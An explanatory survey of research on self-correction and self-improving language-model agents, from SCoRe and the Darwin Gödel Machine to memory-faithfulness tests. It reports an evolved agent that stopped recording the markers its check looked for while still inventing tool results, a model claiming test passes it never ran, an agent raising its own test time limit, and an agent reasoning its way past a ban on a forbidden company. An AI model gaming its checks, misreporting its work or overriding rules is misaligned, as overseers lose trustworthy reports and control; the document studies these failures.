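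Removing either SCoRe's first stage or its bonus roughly halved the gain from correction on MATH. SCoRe also outperformed sampling the same number of answers without correction, which many earlier methods had failed to do. A majority vote among 32 independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers, each revised once beforehand, improved it by 10.5 points.

The model needs no outside evidence when it is used, but the checker supplied such evidence throughout training. Kumar and colleagues also trained the model for only one round of revision, and warned that further rounds might not work as well.

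### What longer reflections teach a model

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, seem to have learned to correct themselves. They often reach an answer and then continue to check and reconsider it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changed the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each point where a response reached a possible answer, and people judged 94 per cent of a sample of these marks to be correct. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

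More than 90 per cent of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures don't cover all self-correction, because Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out cases where a model notices a slip halfway through a calculation, before reaching any answer.

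They then asked why training on long reasoning improves a model if most of the reflection is idle. They took correct responses that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off at the first, second or a later time, up to the sixth. This gave them six training sets of 28 million tokens each, with different amounts of reflection. The set with the least reflection covered 6,754 problems, and the set with the most covered 3,405.

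Models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate, on average, than models trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that a response with many reflections shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first attempt.

Training on reflections changed the models' policy without making them better at correcting themselves. The experiment gave them little chance to learn self-correction, because the training responses had already reached the right answer when the reflections began and so contained few, if any, examples of a mistake and its repair. SCoRe shows that a model can learn to correct itself when training rewards correction directly.

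### Training agents on their own hindsight

An agent that takes many steps has more to reflect on than one that gives a single answer. It may search an online shop, open a product, choose a colour and buy the wrong size, and a score at the end doesn't show which step was at fault. Two methods from 2026 get this information from the agent's own review of its attempt.

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, first tested self-assessment without training. They asked an agent to estimate its progress before each action on WebShop, the simulated shop on which Reflexion failed. This lowered the success rate from 57.4 to 53.5 per cent with a DeepSeek model and from 42.8 to 36.3 per cent with GPT-5.1. In one case the agent mistook an available colour option for one it had already selected, and estimated its progress at 80 per cent.

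Success rose to 59.6 and 47.3 per cent when the agent was first shown examples of progress estimates that the same model had made after seeing the whole attempt and its outcome. Examples with random numbers and invented explanations gave 57.8 and 45.3 per cent, so part of the benefit came simply from seeing other attempts.

Their training method, RePro, builds on this difference. The agent estimates its progress at each step as it works, then estimates its progress at each step again once the outcome is known. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, first provides examples of how to do this. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for succeeding, for steps that in hindsight increased its progress, and for making estimates during the attempt that agree with the later ones.

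On WebShop, RePro raised the success rates of three small Qwen models by 5.8 to 11.6 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. But for the model with 3 billion parameters, RePro's best score, 71.9 per cent, only matched the best score of GiGPO, an existing method.

RetroAgent (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines training with stored lessons. After each attempt, the agent writes a lesson, judges whether it succeeded, and estimates how much of the task it completed. It stores the lesson in memory, and the estimate can earn it a reward even if the attempt failed. For example, an agent whose best average success rate on a shopping task so far is 40 per cent might find the right product but fail to buy it. If it rates that attempt 70 per cent complete, it earns a bonus of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. As its success rate rises, it has to make more progress to earn the same bonus.

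In RetroAgent, the agent makes some training attempts with a stored lesson in its context and others without one. This is meant to help the model absorb the lessons into its weights, so that it no longer depends on the memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, RetroAgent beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 18.3 points on ALFWorld's household chores, 15.4 on WebShop, 27.1 on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9 on MineSweeper.

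One version of RetroAgent also trains the reflections, by rewarding the agent when it correctly judges whether it succeeded. The formula multiplies this reward by the task reward, so if a failed attempt earns nothing, recognising the failure earns nothing either. The agent then has little incentive to report its failures accurately. The other version avoids this problem by telling the agent the outcome and showing it an earlier attempt that ended differently.

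Both methods support the earlier finding that self-critique works better with outside evidence, since the agent either learns the outcome before it reflects or earns reward for judging the outcome correctly. Training can also preserve the result of the critique after the notes are gone.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The other way to make a revision hard to ignore is to put it in the scaffold's code. A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (This is a different team from the one that developed ACE.)

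Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement to itself. It then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
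3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a larger set.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The second step is reflection in the usual sense, but it produces a changed program instead of a note. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

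After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools to view part of a file and to replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

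Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest version, so one bad change hampered all the later ones. The full system did better than both. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line. The archive is a partial remedy for Levitt and March's competency trap, because it gives new methods time to develop even when they perform worse at first.

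The improvements did not depend on the model that had produced them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. This is clearly a strategy revision, but it was slow, as one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### An agent that defeated its own check

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to fix faulty behaviour in the agents. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, followed by an invented result. In one case it reported passing six tests that it had never run.

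To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold put markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents that imitated tool calls less scored higher, up to a maximum of 2.0. The agents had instructions not to change the markers, and Zhang and colleagues hid the code that looked for them.

One agent scored 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another scored 2.0 after only two rounds of changes because it had stopped recording the markers that the check looked for. It could still invent tool results. A comment in its code described the change as a switch to a "structured format".

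Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and report that it happened more often when the agents could see the checking code. We can't tell from the comment whether the model meant to defeat the check or only to tidy the record. The loop can produce this behaviour without any intent to cheat, because it selects for whatever scores well. If the goal is a high score, removing the markers is merely a new strategy, as it is when the coding agent raises its own time limit.

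### The argument that agents should choose how they learn

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent using a procedure that its designers set in advance. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that such procedures will eventually limit agents' improvement. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. They say that metacognition in learning consists of knowing one's abilities and the available methods, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call it extrinsic if the designers do all this in advance and intrinsic if the agent does it while it learns.

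They expect extrinsic procedures to fail when the subject changes or the agent's own ability grows. A procedure that relies on checking final answers works for mathematics but not for tasks without a clear answer. As for ability, an athlete new to a sport improves through simple corrections but later needs a different kind of coaching, and a fixed training loop can't make a similar change. They cite work showing that self-improvement loops lose their effect when a model's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to check its solutions.

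Voyager, the Minecraft agent, is their example of a partial solution. It chooses its next task based on what it can already do, and it did better than a version that followed an expert-written curriculum. But it acquires every skill by the same method and never evaluates whether another method would be better.

Liu and van der Schaar's position paper included no new experiments, but a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine offers a test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several successors, including one that judges agents by how well their descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor most relevant to Liu and van der Schaar's argument. It combines the code that proposes improvements and the code that does the task in one program, so that an agent can rewrite both.

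They tried this on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on new tasks over five runs:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each subject | 0.590 | 0.348 |
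| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came only from correcting that. Even so, the agents that could change how they improved themselves did much better than those that started with the same procedure but couldn't change it. They had added a lasting memory and a way to track their results, and these additions also helped in a new subject, grading mathematical proofs.

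The comparison with the hand-adapted version is less favourable to Liu and van der Schaar. Hyperagents scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results show that an improvement procedure has to suit the task, but not that the agent has to adapt it, though having it do so saves people the work.

### Two systems with a second loop

People can easily confuse changing how they learn with double-loop learning, as the debate over "triple-loop learning" in organizations has shown. In two recent AI systems described with reference to Argyris's ideas, the second loop changes something other than goals.

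*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Argyris and Schön for the observation that a successful organization improves its structure and decision-making as well as its products. The paper's system has two populations of programs. Programs in the first solve a problem, and those in the second, called optimizers, write prompts telling a language model how to improve the solutions. The optimizers also rewrite one another. When several optimizers work on the same solutions, the system compares their results and rates them by wins and losses, as in chess.

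The test problems came from geometry. One was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch another sphere of the same size. Escher-Loop averaged 0.963 there, compared with 0.786 for a standard optimizer written by people and 0.568 for a fixed pool of 50 optimizers. With random ratings the score was 0.739, so improving the optimizers required evidence from real results. On a circle-packing problem, the fixed pool did as well as the evolving one (0.988 and 0.987). Liu and colleagues ran each variant only three times.

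The second loop in Escher-Loop changes how the system searches. Some of the evolved optimizers detected when progress had stalled and switched from refining the best solution to exploring different ones. The function that scores solutions never changes, and the optimizers' ratings also depend on it. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this is single-loop learning in which the method improves, as when marketing managers get better at finding ways to reach the same sales target.

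Luo's *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) is an early account of ReflectiChain, a system that plans semiconductor supply chains in a simulation. Luo calls written reflection single-loop because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and claims "true Double-Loop Learning" for a system that updates them. This changes the basis of Argyris and Schön's distinction from what changes to where the change is stored.

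A later version appears in Luo's *ReflectiChain* (2026). Before each decision, the model proposes several actions, and the system scores them for compliance with rules and for their predicted results. It rejects any that are physically impossible, such as shipping more goods than a warehouse holds. After every three steps, it uses the rewards to adjust a small set of additional weights. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to the original. Without this penalty, the results varied 81 per cent more.

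The agent's goal, set in the prompt, stays the same throughout. It is to keep goods moving as fast as possible while respecting all the constraints, such as a ban on dealing with a particular company. The second loop changes only how the agent pursues this goal, so it is a strategy revision.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, ReflectiChain's stated reasons were consistent with the rules 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for a method that reflects only in words. Its rate of compliance rose much less, from 80.5 to 84.3 per cent, which suggests that the training improved the agent's espoused theory more than its theory-in-use. Its task score fell from 8.12 to 1.85, which Luo attributes to a design that puts compliance before profit.

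In Luo's study, the agent using the rival method came closest to revising its goal. When its usual route was blocked, it reasoned that using a forbidden company would break the rule but was necessary to prevent a wider failure, and that the ultimate goal should come first. It weighed two standards against each other and changed which came first, much as the managers of Argyris and Schön's chemical firm might have done. Luo calls this "goal drift" and designed ReflectiChain to prevent it.

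### Targets set from outside

None of these systems sets its own target:

| System | What changes | What defines success |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Weights | Principles written by people |
| SCoRe | Weights | Correct answers and program tests |
| RePro | Weights | Task outcomes and the agent's progress estimates |
| RetroAgent | Weights and stored lessons | Task outcomes and the agent's progress estimates |
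| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Benchmark scores |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the improvement procedure | Benchmark scores |
| Escher-Loop | Solutions and optimizers | A fixed scoring function |
| ReflectiChain | Weights | A goal and constraints in the prompt |

RePro and RetroAgent come closest to being exceptions, because the agent's own estimates affect its reward, but those estimates measure progress towards a task that someone else chose. By the 1996 definition, changing the weights or the code, like changing a note, is double-loop learning only if it also changes what counts as success.

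Liu and van der Schaar anticipate part of this objection. They concede that people set up every agent, including the instruction to reflect, but reply that what matters is who makes the decisions once learning has begun. This is a reasonable way to decide whether an agent controls how it learns. It doesn't show whether the agent questions its goals, since an agent could choose all its own exercises and methods without ever questioning the benchmark it is trying to pass.

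A better reply is that the target is fixed on purpose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change its own evaluation, but they kept the evaluation fixed in their experiments. If an agent could rewrite its evaluator, a rising score would no longer be evidence of improvement. The agent that removed the markers got a perfect score without changing the evaluator. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggest giving such systems a part that they can't modify and that can evaluate the rest and shut it down. Even then, someone outside the system has to notice when the target itself is wrong, as they did when they looked into how that agent had earned its perfect score.

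## How to tell a revised policy from a patched action

Researchers could read the code of the agent that disabled its own check and see what it had done. The effect of a stored lesson is harder to see because it depends on how a model responds to the text. Experimenters have to infer it from behaviour, and the three views predict different behaviour.

If written reflection is a form of learning, an agent should do what its stored lesson recommends, even on tasks it has never attempted. If self-critique only patches answers unless evidence comes from outside, a critique without such evidence should help no more than another attempt. If lasting revision requires new weights or code, notes should change behaviour less reliably than training or a check built into the scaffold. These disagreements lead to six tests:

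| Question | Test | Control | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour follow the lesson's content? | Scramble the lesson or reverse its advice | Other text of the same length | Strategy |
| Does the change reach new cases with the same cause? | Set new tasks on which the old method fails | The same agent with its memory wiped | Strategy |
| Does it leave other cases alone? | Set tasks that the lesson doesn't fit, and tasks the agent could already do | The same agent with its memory wiped | Strategy |
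| Does it last? | Start new sessions, reorder the tasks and repeat the runs | The same agent with its memory wiped | Strategy or goal |
| Does the agent drop a method when the rule or goal changes? | Change the rule or goal partway through | A run in which nothing changes | Strategy, or goal if the cases separate two standards |
| Does its conduct match its account? | Predict its choices from what it says about itself | Predictions from its past choices | Strategy or goal |

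### Comparing a critique with another attempt

An agent will solve some failed tasks on a second attempt by luck. The control for this is a plain retry, in which the agent gets the original task again with no critique and no reminder of its failure.

Verma (2026) used this control in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, giving small Qwen coding models up to eight more attempts at each Python problem they had failed. The table shows the share of 378 problems each model had solved by the end.

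| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The problem only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also an instruction to diagnose the fault in words | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

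With test results, the smallest model did 6.1 points worse than with plain retries, although its 12.2-point gain over its first attempts could be mistaken for successful self-repair. Verma attributes this to models staying too close to a failed program once they have seen it. Models that saw their failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those that didn't.

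Larger models may not have this problem. *More Bang for the Buck*, a 2026 paper, compared plain retries with retries that included the model's previous answer and a note that it was wrong. With a budget of one attempt per problem on average, this reminder raised the share of GSM8K problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved from 25.1 to 39.9 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the reminder.

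Two methods can make the same number of attempts but use different amounts of computation. Verma's smallest model wrote 345,000 tokens when it diagnosed its faults and 63,000 when it simply retried. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, instead compared methods using equal numbers of tokens. A model wrote 16 independent answers to each of 300 mathematics questions, and Mirzaei calculated how accurate a majority vote would be for each number of answers from one to 16. The resulting curve shows how accurate repeated sampling would have been with the same number of tokens as, say, three rounds of Self-Refine.

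Mirzaei tested seven methods on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none reliably beat this curve. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, although only two of the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Training may change this, since *SRPO*, a 2026 method that trains models to reflect, lost 7.5 points on a mathematics competition when direct retries replaced its reflections.

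Experimenters also have to check that both procedures worked as intended. Mirzaei's smallest model, running Reflexion, marked every first answer correct, so it never produced a reflection. Verma found that a plain retry with randomness turned off returned the identical program, which makes it useless as a control.

Even a clear win over plain retries may be only a patch, since the second attempt is at the same task.

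### Separating a critique's content from its presence

A critique may help regardless of its content, by making the prompt longer or encouraging the model to try something different. Replacing the critique with a placebo measures this effect. The placebo is a text of the same length and format without the useful content, such as a scrambled critique or a critique of another task.

In an invented example, an agent has failed 100 tasks once each, and an experimenter runs three separate second attempts at each task from the same starting point. A plain retry solves 30 tasks, a retry after a self-critique solves 36, and a retry after a scrambled critique solves 35. The self-critique therefore solves six more tasks than the plain retry, but its content accounts for only one of them. The other five come from having critique-like text in the prompt.

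Even the six-point difference is uncertain. If each group had separate tasks, it would take about 500 tasks per group for a difference between 30 and 36 per cent to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold. A difference between 35 and 36 per cent would take about 18,000 per group. Using the same tasks in every group, as here, usually reduces these numbers because every group then gets the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

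The critique also uses tokens. If it uses as many as an attempt does, the plain agent can make two retries with the same number of tokens. Two retries would solve 51 tasks if every task had the same 30 per cent chance each time and a test could recognise a success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the number would probably be lower, but if it were still above 36, the critique would be a poor use of tokens.

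False text can help an agent too. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, had agents imagine the result of each possible action in ALFWorld before choosing one. Two-thirds of the target objects they imagined were not there, yet a Qwen model's success rate rose from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent. True descriptions of the results raised it about as much, to 88.8 per cent. A note that only restated earlier observations produced two-thirds of the gain, so the imagined results probably helped by reminding the model of what it already knew. A scrambled critique could also work as a reminder if it still mentioned the two million rows.

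Irrelevant text can also do harm. In the 2026 study *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, an agent given invented facts instead of a summary of its work looked things up 18 per cent more often than an agent given no summary. A real critique might beat such a placebo only because the placebo confused the agent, so an experiment needs the plain retry as well as the placebo.

Final scores can miss the effect of a critique's content. In *REFLEX*, another 2026 study, a model criticised attempts to swing up a simulated two-part pendulum. When researchers shuffled the evidence given to the critic, the final score was nearly the same, but reaching the target took an average of 14.7 calls, compared with 5.5 when the evidence was not shuffled.

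If reversing a lesson's advice reverses the agent's behaviour, the agent is following the lesson. The lesson may still be wrong, as with the advice about closed cabinets.

### Wiping the memory

In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) points out that an agent can solve 95 per cent of its tasks without getting any better at them. He recommends comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is empty at the start of each task. For an agent that has learned through training or by editing its code, the equivalent control is the earlier version of the model or scaffold.

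Small mistakes can ruin this comparison. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, a 2026 paper, describes several from its own research. In earlier experiments, the scaffold saved records that nothing read, so both agents ran without memory. In another comparison, memory seemed to add 37 points on a set of multiple-choice questions because the researchers had fixed a fault in how the scoring program read one agent's answers but not the other's. With the same program for both, the gain was one point.

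The agent may also fail to find its stored lessons. Lorica describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but the right rule appeared in its context on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Comparing such an agent with one whose memory has been wiped would mostly measure how well the search works.

Results can also vary from run to run. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, a 2026 study, removing the memory lowered the success rate by an average of 6.4 points over five repeats. But the rate rose in two repeats and fell sharply in the other three, so a single pair of runs could have suggested either that the memory helped or that it hurt. *RoutePrism*, also from 2026, found that the order in which an agent built its memory affected its later answers, even when the prompts were equally long.

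Wiping a memory removes plain records of past attempts along with the reflections, so a difference between the two agents shows that the memory matters, but not that the reflections do. *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, a 2026 study, tested 282-token excerpts from the end of stored records. Excerpts that contained the relevant content raised the study's measure of usefulness by 0.31, while those that didn't had almost no effect.

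### New cases and familiar ones

To detect a strategy revision, an experimenter needs new tasks with different details but the same cause of failure, so that a note such as the lamp's location won't help. The experimenter could ask the coding agent to calculate totals by warehouse or by month from other large files. *Continual Learning Bench* uses tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. According to *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, a 2026 paper, it is still unclear whether reflections generalise well enough to help on unseen tasks.

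The agent should also be tested on tasks that resemble the failure but don't call for the lesson, and on tasks it could already do. If the coding agent now analyses the speed of code for a file of 20 rows, or breaks functions that used to pass, the lesson is too broad. LearnAct's repair, which tried to open desks as well as cabinets, would fail this test.

Reflection's benefits and harms can cancel out in an average. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) switched reflection on and off in an agent that played a version of Battleship. The reflection used fixed rules and no language model, and when the agent's predictions kept failing, it changed the agent's search. Over 54 games, the average score for accurate shooting was 0.551 with reflection and 0.552 without it, but on individual boards the effect of reflection ranged from −0.148 to +0.140.

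Jung and Son conclude that reflection helped on some boards and hurt on others. Their game records support this, but they played only three games per version on each board, so chance could explain some of the differences. Playing the same version twice on each board would show how much the results vary by chance.

These tests depend on the experimenter's diagnosis of what caused each failure. If two failures only seem to have the same cause, a sound lesson from one will appear not to transfer to the other.

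### When the rule changes without notice

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number. The person learns only whether each match is right and has to work out the rule. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Psychologists count further matches by the old rule as perseverative errors and record other mistakes separately. Reversal learning is a simpler version in which one of two options brings a reward until the rewards switch, and the researcher measures how long the person keeps choosing the option that used to be rewarded.

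Results from three 2025 studies conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that language models sorted cards much less accurately than people, and that their perseverative errors did not become rarer as they saw more of the new rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, every model except DeepSeek found the first rule faster than people did, but finding the first rule doesn't require giving up an old one. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* found that models that can process images were as cognitively flexible as people.

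*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared 10 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 11 people. The best models did as well as the people or better when the cards were described in words. Weaker models had trouble with pictures, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

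In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), both people and models sometimes switched to a new rule after a single error, then responded correctly to items they had not yet seen under that rule. In other sessions they relearned the responses gradually. The sudden switch is better evidence of a revised strategy, since gradual relearning could be a series of separate corrections. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, responded only weakly and variably to a reversal, and in some runs not at all.

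*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turned card sorting into a test for agents. Each agent scheduled meetings using three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at a time. Ye changed the working group without notice. At each later change, Ye saved the agent's state and continued from it in three ways: with the same group still working, with an earlier group working again, and with a group that had never worked before. The table shows how often the agents completed their tasks after the first split.

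| Model | Same group | Earlier group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The first column is the control, in which nothing changed. Gemini failed 20 per cent of the time there, so its 26 per cent failure rate with an earlier group may not be a response to the change.

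Ye also calculated the share of tool calls that went to the working group after each change, and multiplied these shares together to get a score for the whole run. GPT-5.5 completed most of its tasks but scored only 0.14 because it kept calling the other groups as well. This behaviour is closer to hedging than to persistence. Ye counts a return to the old group as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group before the change.

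Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever tool had worked last and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's and Gemini's scores changed little (0.13 to 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.32). Written advice can therefore change one model's strategy a lot and another's very little. But Ye wrote this advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents could have produced it by reflecting.

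The agents in Ye's experiment, like the models in Haznitrama and colleagues' study, had the session history in their context, so the results show whether they can adapt within a session, but not whether the change would last into a new one. These are also tests of strategy revision, because the goal stays the same throughout, with a correct match or a completed task always counting as success.

### When the goal changes

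Agents, like people, need to be tested on cases where the old standard and the new one would lead to different behaviour. If the coding agent has begun to return estimates when exact totals are slow, the experimenter can give it new files with no time limit. If it returns exact totals, the estimates were probably a way of coping with the limit. If it still returns estimates, it may have stopped treating exactness as necessary. The wiped agent has to do the same tasks for comparison, because the model may never have given exactness much weight.

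A useful check on the agent that raised the time limit in its test file is to ask it for exact totals but test only its speed. An agent whose only goal is to pass may return a quick estimate, while one whose goal is correct totals will still calculate them. Neither result proves which goal the agent has, because several goals can produce the same behaviour, but each new case can rule some of them out.

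The developer can also change the goal openly, for instance by dropping the time limit and asking for the simplest possible code. If the agent keeps building indexes, it has kept a method that no longer serves the goal. If it switches to simple code, it has followed an instruction, which doesn't show that it would question a standard by itself.

### Comparing conduct with the agent's account

An experimenter can compare the coding agent's espoused theory with its theory-in-use by asking whether it will check running time before it writes code for a large file, then counting how often it does. The experimenter can also test whether the agent's past behaviour was a better predictor of these checks than its answer.

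The question and the tasks should be in separate sessions, with no record of the answer in memory. Otherwise the agent may act on its answer only because the answer is still in its context. Even with this separation, behaviour that matches the answer is not evidence of learning, since an agent can also correctly predict that it will write the slow version.

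## Whether stored lessons cause later behaviour

Scrambling an agent's stored text, or replacing it with a placebo, can show whether the agent's behaviour depends on the text's content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports large-scale tests of this kind. The paper calls an agent faithful to its experience if its decisions causally depend on that experience.

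### Changing what the agent reads

Zhao and colleagues distinguish raw from condensed experience. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of a past attempt that succeeded. In one example, an agent looks up two people on Wikipedia, finds when each died, and answers which died first. Condensed experience is what this reference calls a lesson. One lesson for the same kind of question is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous.

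They tested four memory systems. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory (which serves a team of agents) give agents both kinds of experience. ReasoningBank gives them only lessons. The 13 models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine sets of tasks included factual questions, mathematics, household chores in ALFWorld and errands on simulated websites.

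| Intervention | Used on | What the agent reads instead |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Records and lessons | Nothing, not even a heading |
| Empty | Records and lessons | The usual heading with nothing under it |
| Irrelevant | Records and lessons | Records of unrelated tasks, or remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Shuffle | Records | The same steps in random order |
| Corrupt | Lessons | The lesson with error markers in place of some words |
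| Filler | Lessons | Strings of symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

Changing the raw records usually lowered scores substantially. On ALFWorld, a team of agents using the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 78.4 per cent of its tasks with G-Memory. When irrelevant records replaced the reference examples that people had selected, it completed 47.8 per cent. Blanking the records of the agents' own attempts lowered the score by 6.8 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in those records lowered the score from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent.

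Changes to the lessons usually made little difference. The Qwen3 team still completed 77.6 per cent of its tasks when its lessons were replaced with symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL, scored 53 on a set of factual questions with its original lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones. Larger models were no more sensitive to the changes than smaller ones, even though each model in ExpeL writes its own lessons and the larger ones should have had better lessons to follow.

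These results rule out large effects more firmly than small ones. The factual question set had only 100 items, so the comparison could miss a benefit of a few points. The 30-point drop on ALFWorld is much too large to be due to chance.

The corrupted lessons are also a weak test. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, error markers replace a few words, but most of the advice is still legible. An agent that followed the corrupted lesson would behave much as if the lesson were intact. The irrelevant and filler versions don't have this problem.

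### When symbols work as well as lessons

The agents may have ignored their lessons because the raw records gave them something better to copy. ReasoningBank can be used to test this explanation because it supplies no raw records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of websites. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, barely lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. These changes had similarly little effect on Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

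The filler is a placebo, and it worked about as well as the real lessons. Having a block of text labelled as past experience seems to have helped, regardless of its content. In a comparison with an agent that has no memory, like the one behind ReasoningBank's reported gains, this effect would be mistaken for an effect of the lessons. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the lessons may have been part of the agent's espoused theory but not its theory-in-use.

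### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons for the agents' failures. They examined website tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them, and found three kinds of failure: the lessons distracted the agent from the user's request, made it rely on assumptions that didn't fit the page, or led it to draw a conclusion before checking. Distraction accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of these failures with Qwen3-32B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the proportions varied by website, and half the failures on the maps site were premature conclusions.

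In one case, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent had one lesson that recommended searching with precise keywords and another about what to do when a search finds nothing. It typed the keywords, never pressed Enter, and reported that the shop had no such chargers. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter and found models priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

The agent's reasoning referred to both lessons, so they probably influenced the agent, though for the worse. Lessons that help on some tasks and hurt on others can leave the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues examined only the cases where adding lessons coincided with failure, so their analysis doesn't show how the harm compares with the benefit. Some of those failures may also be due to chance differences between two runs.

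The evaluation's verdicts aren't always reliable either. In another example, a user asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent without lessons gives the total for order 170, and the evaluation marks this correct. But order 170 is dated May 2023 in a further example, so it can't be the one the user meant. The agent with lessons at least chose an order from 2022, but the evaluation marked it wrong.

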